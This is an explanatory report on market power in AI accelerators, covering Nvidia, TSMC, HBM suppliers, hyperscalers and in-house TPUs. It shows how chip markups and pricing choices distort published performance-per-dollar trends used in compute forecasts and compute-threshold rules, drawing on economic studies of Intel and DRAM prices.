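# Market power in AI chips and its effect on compute forecasts and governance

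## How AI chips are made, sold and priced

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. Chips and computing time on them are the biggest expense in the field. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI's inputs, puts them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

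AI chips sell for several times what they cost to make. Five companies design most of them, one company in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the leading ones, and three companies supply most of their memory. The price of computation therefore depends partly on engineering, partly on bargaining power, and partly on which component is scarce that year. Forecasters of AI progress and officials who regulate computing power often know only the price, and they tend to treat a drop in price as a sign that the technology has improved.

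### From a design to a rented hour

Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and it became the most widely used AI chip of the next two years. Nvidia designed the chip but has no chip factories, so it pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for wafers, the discs of silicon on which TSMC prints many copies of the processor. Printing the smallest features requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Part of what Nvidia pays TSMC therefore goes to ASML.

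A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so the H100 carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply, and HBM is now the most expensive component of an AI chip. Nvidia buys HBM from the memory makers, who ship it to TSMC. TSMC joins the memory and processor into a single module using CoWoS, a type of advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these steps delays the rest.

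Nvidia often sells finished modules to server makers such as Dell or Supermicro, which typically combine eight of them with ordinary processors and networking parts and sell the complete server. Epoch AI, in the methodology behind its chip sales figures, cites an estimate that an eight-GPU H100 server sells for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. Nvidia also sells complete servers, and its newer Blackwell generation is usually sold as a rack of 72 GPUs. The quoted price of a chip therefore depends on whether it includes a share of the surrounding equipment. A Blackwell GPU costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000 on its own and roughly $40,000 to $50,000 as one seventy-second of a rack.

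The company that buys the server is usually a cloud firm. The largest, called "hyperscalers", are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, while smaller specialists such as CoreWeave are called "neoclouds". Most of them rent computing time to others, including the best-known AI developers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI's computing power comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its share on long-term contracts. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and the infrastructure around it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. When a developer rents an Nvidia chip, the payment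 has to cover margins for the cloud firm, the server maker, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers.

Google gets its TPUs without going through Nvidia. It decides on the architecture, and Broadcom, a large chip company, turns that into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google then buys them from Broadcom, so it pays Broadcom's margin and TSMC's but not Nvidia's. The price it pays is its procurement cost. Amazon's arrangement is similar. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's work on chip components. TPUs and Trainium are in-house chips, which a firm designs mainly for its own data centres. Nvidia and its closest rival, AMD, make merchant chips, which they sell on the open market.

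That distinction has started to weaken. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's chief executive told analysts the company was shipping growing numbers of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Benzinga's *Alphabet Just Took Its AI Chip Offensive Directly to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Google booked its first revenue from TPU systems inside customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026.

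### Units of computation, and two kinds of price

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses and a chip by how many FLOP it can do per second (FLOP/s).

A chip's speed rating depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Formats range from 32 bits down to 4, and halving the width roughly doubles the speed. Total Processing Performance (TPP) corrects for this by multiplying peak operations per second, counted in trillions, by the bit width. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, has a TPP of 16,000 either way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, instead uses H100-equivalents, which divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU comes to about 2.3. Both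 measures use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach.

AI chips can be bought outright or rented by the hour. Nvidia disclosed in late 2025 that it had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or about $25,000 each. Epoch AI thinks such chips probably last three to six years. If a chip is never idle, $25,000 spread over that time comes to between 48 and 95 cents an hour. Actual rents have to be higher, because they also cover the rest of the server, the building, electricity, idle hours and the cloud firm's profit. Rents can also rise or fall every month with demand, while the purchase price is fixed at the time of sale.

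Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of chip price. Its inverse gives the price per FLOP for a given working life and utilisation (the share of time the chip is busy). Price-performance is more informative than the sticker price. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, yet Epoch AI finds that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Some of that gain comes from the move to shorter number formats.

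### Margin, markup and market power

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. Markup is price divided by that cost, or 1/(1 − *m*) for a gross margin of *m*. Nvidia's gross margin on GPUs is about 75%, so its markup is about 4, and about $25 of every $100 in sales covers production. Epoch AI applies this markup to the H200, which is an H100 with more memory. The extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, so it should add about $4,000 to the price.

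Converting gross margins to markups (price divided by cost) shows price increases that look small as changes in margin. A margin of 50% is a markup of 2, and a margin of 80% is a markup of 5. When a firm's margin rises from 75% to 80%, its price has gone up by a quarter for the same cost. Gross margin also leaves out research and development, so it overstates profit. Nvidia's costs include the margins of TSMC and the memory makers, so its markup is over prices that already include its suppliers' markups.

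A seller has market power if it can keep its price above marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, without losing most of its buyers. Nvidia's market power comes partly from software. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) describes CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary toolkit of ready-made code for AI work. A company that builds its products on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia's hardware, so switching is a nuisance even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. The rival's advantage has to be large enough to cover the cost of rewriting the code.

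High prices can also result from limited manufacturing capacity. If chip factories and memory makers are already at full capacity and need a year or more to expand, the price rises until enough buyers drop out, even with twenty competing chip designers. Economists call the resulting income a scarcity rent. In a company's accounts it looks the same as profit from market power, because both appear as margin. New factories would eliminate a scarcity rent but not the advantage that CUDA gives Nvidia.

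Buyers have bargaining power too. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis put the price of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, depending on whether the customer was a hyperscaler or a neocloud, even though the engineering was the same.

### How concentrated each stage is

Only one company supplies extreme ultraviolet machines, and TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took 75% of the revenue of all pure-play foundries (firms that only make chips to other companies' designs), up from 73%, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint reported in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). That figure covers every kind of chip, so it understates TSMC's share of leading-edge AI chips. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. They come from a separate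 manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC.

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of these chips and over 66% of their computing capacity, which implies that the average Nvidia chip was about twice as powerful as the average rival chip. *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. In the same week Koh cited industry estimates that Nvidia had around 80% of the market for high-end data-centre chips.

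These figures need not conflict. The quarterly estimates that Epoch AI publishes give units, capacity and spending for each chip type, and adding them up for a single quarter, the third of 2024, gives three quite different markets:

| Designer | Share of units | Share of capacity | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47% | 61% | 80% |
| Google | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 17% | 10% | 2% |
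| AMD | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% | 6% |

The estimates slightly understate Amazon's share of spending because they put no price on its first-generation chips. A larger distortion comes from using two kinds of price. The database uses what customers pay for Nvidia and AMD chips, but what Google pays Broadcom for TPUs. Nvidia's share of spending is therefore higher than its share of computing power partly because its prices include its own profit margin, while the TPU prices include none for Google. Koh does not specify what the 80% is a share of, but the industry estimates probably refer to sales.

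Nvidia's share of capacity may be falling. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

Buyers are nearly as concentrated as sellers. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They also accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's work on chip ownership. Venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, $60.1 billion of it from hyperscalers. He points out that these same customers are building chips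 to replace Nvidia's. Neoclouds and AI developers, which accounted for the other $47.5 billion, mostly have no such alternative and therefore have less bargaining power.

### Why a price is hard to interpret

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that forecasters consult, reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It lists more powerful and cost-effective processors, more chips and longer training as the three sources of growth in the computation used to train new models. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49, spending has to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to account for the rest.

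Performance per dollar depends on a chip's price, which is its production cost times the seller's markup. Suppose a chip costs $6,000 to make and sells for $24,000, a markup of 4. If a strong rival appears and the seller cuts its markup to 2, the price falls to $12,000 and performance per dollar doubles without any technical improvement. In a shortage, sellers can raise their margins enough to offset real technical gains, leaving the price of computation unchanged.

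The gap between the market price of a chip and what a company pays for its own chips has a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a sixth-generation TPU, which has 93% of the H100's peak speed, while buyers pay $25,000 for an H100. The chips differ in memory and much else, but a large part of that gap is Nvidia's margin. If Google's chips become a larger part of the mix, average performance per dollar will go up for that reason alone.

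The same ambiguity affects the law. Several governments have adopted compute thresholds, which impose legal duties on developers whose computation, or spending on it, exceeds a set amount. Where the threshold is a sum of money, a change in Nvidia's margin can change whether the rule covers a model, even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

The timing of the 49% trend also makes it hard to treat as a rate of invention. Price-performance was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over most new spending. Blackwell was a better design, but Nvidia also chose its price, so the trend reflects both design and pricing.

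## What the published price-per-FLOP series measure

Published estimates of growth in AI chips' computation per dollar range from about 30% to 49% a year. Over five years, computation per dollar would grow 3.7 times at the low rate and 7.3 times at the high rate, so a forecaster's choice of series can change the projection by a factor of two. The estimates draw on overlapping data but differ because they use different chips, number formats and prices.

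### Epoch AI's series of chips sold

The 49% figure comes from Epoch AI, which looked at the chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For every quarter it adds up the TPP of all the chips and divides by everything buyers spent on them:

*performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)*

Both sums include every type of chip. The result is the average TPP per dollar across chip types, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. A chip with high TPP per dollar has little effect on the average if buyers spend little on it.

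The sums cover 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six of Google's TPUs, two of Huawei's Ascend chips, Amazon's Trainium2, and one from the Chinese firm Cambricon. Epoch AI leaves out Amazon's older chips and several chips whose sales it does not track, such as Intel's Gaudi and Microsoft's Maia. It converts all spending into late-2025 dollars using the US consumer price index.

The last quarter of 2025 is a useful example. GB200 and GB300 are the versions of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs used in 72-GPU racks. The baseline, set to 1, is an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

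| Chip | Spending (billions) | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $32.0 | 2.33 |
| GB200 | $15.5 | 1.76 |
| Google TPU v6e | $1.6 | 5.88 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $1.3 | 4.38 |
| H100 and H200 | $0.6 | 1.00 |
| All others | $9.0 | 2.42 |

The spending-weighted average is about 2.3. The Google and Amazon chips look far better than Nvidia's, partly because Epoch AI prices them at procurement cost, but they have little effect on the average because they account for only 5% of spending.

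A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarters and got growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66%, comes from refitting the trend to random resamples of the data, so it probably reflects scatter between quarters but not uncertainty about the prices. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45%.

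A constant growth rate describes these data poorly. Performance per dollar rose by about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Growth between the first and last quarters averaged about 40% a year. The fit gives a higher number because it puts most weight on changes near the middle of the period, and performance per dollar barely changed in the quarters at either end.

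In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and H200 accounted for 70% of spending and Blackwell had not yet shipped. By the end of 2025, Blackwell accounted for 79%, and each dollar spent on it bought about twice as much computation. The switch was largely over by then, and average computation per dollar rose by less than 3% in the final quarter. The series therefore depends on how quickly companies replace one generation with the next and how good the new one is. It also counts chips when they are sold, which can be months before they are running in a data centre.

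### Series built on launch prices

Other researchers count each chip once, at its release price. Much of their data comes from a second Epoch AI dataset, which has specifications for over 180 accelerators and takes release prices from news coverage and price archives. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses this dataset's GPUs but not its TPUs, and divides each chip's peak 32-bit speed by its release price in 2024 dollars.

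Epoch AI's earlier estimates also used release prices. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (39% a year) for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years (32% a year) for GPUs in general. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave the lower figure that many people still cite.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released since the mid-2000s. Its fitted exponential trends show performance per dollar growing by 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit. Release prices rose by about 15% a year over the same period, so speed must have grown much faster than that.

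| Series | How chips count | Speed | Price | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold | By spending | TPP | One estimated purchase price per chip | Consumer prices |
| Our World in Data | Once each | 32-bit peak | Launch price | Consumer prices |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Once each | 16-bit and 32-bit peak, separately | Launch price | None |

The inflation adjustment makes the least difference. It accounts for the gap between 45% and 49% in Epoch AI's series, which is typical of recent years, and would add a few points to the 41% figure. Our World in Data says no price index exists for AI goods, so it uses consumer prices, which at least indicate what else the money could have bought.

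### Which chips count

A trend fitted to launch prices gives a rarely used chip as much weight as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues say this is one reason their results differ from Epoch AI's earlier ones. Epoch AI covered about 170 devices from many makers, while Del Sozzo and colleagues covered only the Nvidia data-centre chips that most AI companies use. They also review work by Baily and colleagues, who included laptop and desktop GPUs and found that the price of a given speed fell by about 24% a year, equivalent to 32% annual growth in performance per dollar.

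Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly for the best chip of each year than for Nvidia's whole range. The top chips' performance grew faster, but their prices also rose faster, by almost 23% a year.

Weighting by spending removes the problem of obscure chips, but it also makes the trend depend on what people can buy. In late 2024, for example, about a tenth of the spending went on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia sold in China because of export controls, and this pulled the average down.

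### Which number format counts

Nvidia's newer GPUs do arithmetic on general-purpose CUDA cores and on tensor cores, which do the matrix multiplications that make up most AI work. An H100's tensor cores can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 495 trillion 32-bit ones. The H200 has the same processor, and its general-purpose cores can do only 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second.

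Depending on which of these numbers is used, a new generation of chips can show almost no improvement per dollar. Epoch AI lists the GB200 at 90 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, only a third more than the H200, and its price is higher by about the same proportion. A buyer who needed 32-bit general-purpose arithmetic would therefore have gained almost nothing per dollar from Blackwell. But the same chip gives 1.76 times as much TPP per dollar as the H100.

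Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor speeds wherever a chip has tensor cores, whereas Epoch AI's earlier work analysed tensor and non-tensor cores separately. Del Sozzo's team argues for pooling them because they compete for space on the same chip. This choice, together with the narrower range of chips, explains why the team found 16-bit speed growing by 62% a year and Epoch AI found 36%.

TPP is meant to make number formats comparable, and this works when halving the bit width doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's B300, the GPU inside the GB300, is an exception. It does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second but 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones, about three times as many, so its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits.

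Epoch AI's score of 2.33 for the GB300 is consistent with the chip's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, and at the middle of the range of prices that Epoch AI considers likely, the score would be about 1.5, which is worse than the score of the GB200, the chip it replaced. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed cuts the fitted growth rate of the whole series from 49% to about 40% a year, because the chip accounted for more than half of all spending by the end of 2025.

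Which figure is better depends on the work. Companies run finished models in 4-bit arithmetic, so they benefit from the extra speed. Training usually needs more precision, so a company that buys GB300s for training probably gets less out of them than their TPP implies. Number formats also cannot keep shrinking, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out in discussing "Huang's law", the claim that Nvidia's chips became 1,000 times faster at AI between 2016 and 2024. The comparison uses 16-bit operations on the older chip and 4-bit operations on the newer one, and it assumes that the newer chip can skip many of the zeros in the data. Those two changes account for a factor of about eight in the claimed speedup.

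### Peak speed and realised speed

All of these series use peak speeds. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's published peaks assume a boosted clock speed that the chip can hold only for a limited time before it overheats and slows down.

SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares chips by the cost of producing text with them, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the cheapest system was a B300 server, at $1.41 per million tokens. The same number of tokens cost $2.10 on a rack of GB300s and $5.92 on a rack of GB200s, nearly three times as much as on a server with the older B200. The GB200's rated speed is slightly higher than the B200's, so a comparison based on peak speed would have shown a much smaller difference. AMD's MI355X could not reach the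 required response speed. The systems ran different software and the test covered only one model, so the ranking could easily change on another task.

Realised performance can also grow faster than peak performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index by Jason Li that rates chips for running models on memory and chip-to-chip connections as well as speed. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A series based on peak speed would have missed much of what buyers gained.

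### A chip or a whole server

Epoch AI's series of chips sold uses the price of the chip alone. An older Epoch AI series on leading GPUs uses one-eighth of the price of a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, so that it includes the cost of the server and its connections.

The two methods can give very different results for the same upgrade. The H100 is about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100. Epoch AI reports that a standalone A100 cost about $10,000 to $15,000 in 2023, while an H100 cost around $30,000. At those prices, the H100 gave only about 27% more computation per dollar. In servers, the A100 launched at about $25,000 per GPU in 2020 and the H100 cost about $34,000 per GPU in 2023, so computation per dollar more than doubled.

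The two A100 prices differ partly because the server price dates from launch and the standalone price from three years later, when a better chip was already on sale. Still, server prices are closer to what a data centre pays, while chip prices are closer to what Nvidia charges for its GPUs. If the cost of cooling and networking around each chip rises, a series based on chip prices will overstate how much more compute buyers get per dollar.

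### Where pricing behaviour enters

Nvidia does not publish list prices for its best chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the release price "more of a theoretical economic notion" because large customers negotiate bulk deals. The researchers could not find a price for roughly a third of the GPUs in their dataset, so they excluded those GPUs from their per-dollar calculations.

Epoch AI assembles its prices from press reports, analysts' estimates and company statements, which often conflict. In March 2024, CNBC wrote that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. In September, the *Financial Times* cited SemiAnalysis for a price of $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. Nvidia's disclosure implies an average of $25,000, but Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue points to about $30,000. Epoch AI settled on $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025.

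These choices affect the trend. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sold by dividing revenue by price, so if it sets a price 10% too high, its estimate of chips sold will be too low and its estimate of performance per dollar will be about 9% too low. If the H100 cost $22,000 in the third quarter of 2024, as the *Financial Times* report suggests, performance per dollar in that quarter was about 17% higher than the published value. That difference is larger than the series' increase over the previous six quarters, so some of the flat stretch before Blackwell may come from the assumption that the H100's price fell slowly.

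The H100's score rises from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 in late 2025, although the chip did not get faster. Lower assumed prices account for about 15% of improvement and inflation for most of the rest. Every other chip in the series has one fixed price, so the series does not change if Nvidia discounts the GB200 to clear stock or dealers charge extra during a shortage. Series based on launch prices miss all later price changes, because they record each chip's price only once.

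Prices also differ between buyers at the same time. HSBC analysts put a rack of GB300s at about $3 million, while Apple, which buys far fewer AI chips than the big cloud firms, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a price index for AI hardware found sellers advertising eight-GPU B300 servers for $399,999 to $682,000, though actual sale prices may be much lower.

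The growth rate is more reliable than the price levels because it depends mainly on the ratio between the prices of successive generations, so an error that changes both prices by the same percentage cancels out. Hashrate Index's typical asking prices come to $68,035 per GPU for a B300 server and $40,555 for an H100 server, both more than 50% above the chip prices that Epoch AI uses. But the ratio of the B300 price to the H100 price is similar, at 1.68 for Hashrate Index and about 1.66 for Epoch AI. A change in Nvidia's markup from one generation to the next would still affect the growth rate, and none of these series separates the markup from the cost of making the chip.

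## Separating technical progress from changes in markup

Performance per dollar can be calculated from speeds and prices alone, but separating technical progress from changes in markup also requires the cost of making the chip. Economists worked through this problem about twenty years ago for Intel's processors and for memory chips, after many of their colleagues had treated falling chip prices as a direct measure of technical progress. The same method works for AI chips, although much less cost data is available.

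### Markup times cost

Let *P* be a chip's price, *C* the cost of producing it and *Q* its performance, for example its TPP. Then

*P/Q = (P/C) × (C/Q)*

The price of a unit of performance is the markup times the cost of a unit of performance. Competition and scarcity mostly determine the markup, and engineering mostly determines the cost. Performance per dollar is the inverse, *Q/P*, so it falls when the markup rises. In growth rates (strictly, changes in natural logarithms, which add up exactly):

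*growth in performance per dollar = growth in performance per dollar of cost − growth in markup*

The price per unit of performance equals the markup, *P/C*, times the production cost per unit of performance. This is true by definition, so only the inputs are open to dispute. Performance does not appear in the markup, so the choice between 8-bit and 4-bit speed, or between peak and realised speed, changes the cost term but not the markup. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO* reports an extreme example, Nvidia's claim that moving from the H200 to the GB300 doubled FLOP per dollar but cut the cost of producing a token 35-fold. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the larger number, but its markup on each chip is the same under either measure.

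A markup distorts the growth rate of computation per dollar only when the markup changes. Suppose two firms have identical costs and both improve their performance per dollar of cost by 49% a year, but one sells at a markup of 4 and the other at 1.25. Each year, the first firm's customers get less than a third as much computation per dollar as the second's, but the amount they get still grows by 49% a year. Similarly, a steady 75% margin at Nvidia would lower the price-performance curve without changing its slope.

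Whether to remove the markup from chip prices depends on the purpose. Aizcorbe (2005) points out in *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* that a company buying chips pays the markup, so the full price is the right figure for working out what it can afford. But measuring how fast the chip industry itself is improving requires marginal cost, and price is a poor substitute for marginal cost if the seller has market power.

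### How much a changing margin can hide

Suppose a seller's gross margin rises from 60% to 75%. The markup goes from 2.5 to 4, so the price rises by a factor of 1.6 for the same production cost. If performance per dollar of cost grows by 49% a year, the time needed to make up the difference is

*ln 1.6 ÷ ln 1.49 = 0.470 ÷ 0.399 ≈ 1.2 years*

Buyers lose about 14 months of progress. If the margin falls from 75% to 60% instead, they get 14 months of progress early.

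The effect of a margin change on measured growth in performance per dollar depends on how long the change takes. If a dollar buys 100 units of performance today and technical progress raises that by 49% a year, it will buy 222 units in two years at a constant margin. With the same technical progress, it will buy only 139 units if the margin rises from 60% to 75% over those two years, which looks like growth of 18% a year. If the margin instead falls from 75% to 60%, it will buy 355 units, which looks like growth of 88% a year.

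| Years over which the margin changes | Apparent growth, margin rising from 60% to 75% | Apparent growth, margin falling from 75% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7% a year | 138% a year |
| 2 | 18% a year | 88% a year |
| 5 | 36% a year | 64% a year |
| 10 | 42% a year | 56% a year |

Short series are therefore the most vulnerable to this distortion, and Epoch AI's series of chips sold covers only three years. The distortion stops when the margin settles. If a growth rate of 88% a year were measured during a two-year fall in margins and projected forward for a decade, the result would be about ten times too high. A markup can fall from 4 to 1 only once, and that fall equals about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year.

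### Intel in the 1990s

Chip prices fell very fast in the late 1990s, while US productivity growth picked up. The economist Dale Jorgenson suggested that chips were a cause of the pickup. In later estimates, the semiconductor industry accounted for nearly three-quarters of the acceleration in multifactor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital do not explain. But Intel dominated the processor market and sold its chips at several times their cost. If its margins were shrinking, some of the apparent technical progress was a fall in its markup.

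Aizcorbe, an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, used estimates from the research firm MicroDesign Resources of the price, cost and shipments of each Intel chip from 1993 to 1999. The first step was to build a price index that held quality constant. The usual tool is a matched-model index, which averages the price changes of each product from one period to the next and never compares an old chip directly with a new one.

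Suppose an old chip costs $800, then drops to $400 just as a better chip arrives at $800. A year later the new chip has also dropped to $400. The price of the newest chip on sale has halved, but the matched-model index has halved twice, a fall of 75%. The index falls further because buyers were willing to pay twice as much for the new chip when both were on sale, so the method treats it as twice as good.

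Intel's chips typically launched at $600 to $1,000 and sold for under $100 by the time they left the market. Each quarter, the matched-model index fell by 24.4%, while the average price of the chips Intel sold fell by only 2.1%. Aizcorbe attributed the 22.3-point gap to better chips, then split the small change in average price into cost and markup.

| Source of change | Contribution to the price index, points per quarter |
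|---|---|
| Better chips | −22.3 |
| Production cost per chip | +3.7 |
| Intel's markup | −5.8 |
| Total | −24.4 |

The cost of a chip rose because Intel introduced new families quickly and each was expensive to make at first. Intel's gross margin on processors fell from 88.2% in 1993 to 72.8% in 1999, a drop in markup from about 8.5 to 3.7, as rivals competed harder and the Asian recession hurt demand. Technology, meaning better chips net of their higher cost, accounts for 18.6 of the 24.4 points, so reading the whole index as technology overstates progress by almost a third.

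The size of the markup effect depends on how markups are averaged. Intel's total revenue and cost imply that its markup fell by 3 or 4 points a quarter, less than Aizcorbe's estimate of 5.8, probably because Aizcorbe averaged markups chip by chip, with weights based on revenue. The estimates also use each chip's cost six to twelve months after release, when few chips are defective, so they miss the higher costs at launch.

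Prices started to fall faster almost entirely because the chips improved faster. The price index fell by about 17% a quarter before 1996 and 29% a quarter afterwards, but the falling markup accounted for 5.8 percentage points of the decline in both periods.

### Memory chips and the slowdown after 2001

The fall in chip prices slowed again in 2001. This matters more for AI chips than the boom does, because slower price declines are easy to mistake for slower technical progress.

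The table splits annual price changes into the same kinds of components over a longer period. The processor figures come from Intel's accounts and shipments, and the DRAM figures from those of Micron, the largest American memory maker. DRAM is the standard memory chip, which makers also stack to produce HBM. "Cost" means cost per transistor, and "other quality" covers improvements other than transistor count, as well as any measurement error. The components do not sum exactly to the price change because the table leaves out a small interaction term.

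| Chip and period | Quality-adjusted price, % a year | Markup | Cost per transistor | Other quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 1990–95 | −14.9 | +14.5 | −24.6 | −1.2 |
| Memory, 1995–2001 | −53.6 | −14.7 | −45.0 | −0.5 |
| Memory, 2001–04 | −11.1 | +10.9 | −24.8 | +5.5 |
| Processors, 1988–94 | −30.0 | +2.8 | −32.1 | +0.2 |
| Processors, 1994–2001 | −63.1 | −5.3 | −34.7 | −25.0 |
| Processors, 2001–04 | −40.5 | +11.2 | −25.5 | −23.4 |

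Judging by prices, the rate of progress in memory more than tripled in 1995 and then fell by four-fifths in 2001. The rate changed less when measured by costs, whose annual decline went from 25% to 45% and back to 25%. Changes in the markup made both shifts look larger than they were. In the early 1990s Micron's rising markup absorbed more than half of its cost savings, and after 1995 new factories oversupplied the market and the markup collapsed.

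A markup can change a lot without any change in market power. Intel had far more market power than Micron, but Micron's markup was more volatile because memory is close to a commodity, and its price depends on whether the world has too many or too few factories.

The return to slower declines in processor prices after 2001 coincided with a recovery in Intel's markup. The markup had been falling, which helped lower prices, and its rise now worked against further declines. The share of the slowdown attributed to the markup depends on the choice of dividing year. Moving it from 2001 to 2000 cuts the swing in the markup to about 5 points and makes cost the main factor.

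The engineering evidence is less ambiguous. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) measures how long Intel took to shrink the smallest feature on its chips by 30%. This took an average of 2.9 years until 1994 and 1.9 years from then until 2014, with no change in pace after 2004. Intel's own figures for its most advanced processors show cost per transistor falling steadily, by about 35% a year, from 1995 to 2005. Technical progress therefore sped up in the 1990s, though by less than prices suggested, and it probably did not slow down in 2001.

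The large "other quality" figures for processors are a weakness in this method. They account for most of the acceleration after 1994. Intel was improving its chip architecture in ways that transistor counts miss, but buyers may also have become willing to pay more for speed as the internet spread, and the data are not enough to separate the two effects.

### When list prices stop moving

A matched-model index depends on sellers repricing their old products. Until about 2001, Intel cut the list price of every new desktop processor within a year of its launch. According to Byrne and colleagues, it did so for only about 60% of the processors launched between 2004 and 2009, and about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. If old chips keep their prices until Intel withdraws them, a matched-model index hardly moves, however good the new chips are.

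In an example from *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024), Intel sold the i5-6400 processor for $182 from 2015 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400 at the same price. Buyers got a faster chip for the same money, but a strict matched-model index would show no change because neither chip's price ever changed.

The official US producer price index for microprocessors used this method, and it fell by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. That looked like the end of rapid progress in chips. Byrne and colleagues replaced the method with a hedonic regression, which estimates how price depends on quality across all the chips on sale and then asks how much the price of a given quality has changed. For each pair of neighbouring years they estimated

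*ln P = a + b × ln S + d × D*

where *S* is the chip's score on standard computing tasks and *D* is 1 in the later year and 0 in the earlier one. The coefficient *d* gives the change in price for a chip of the same score.

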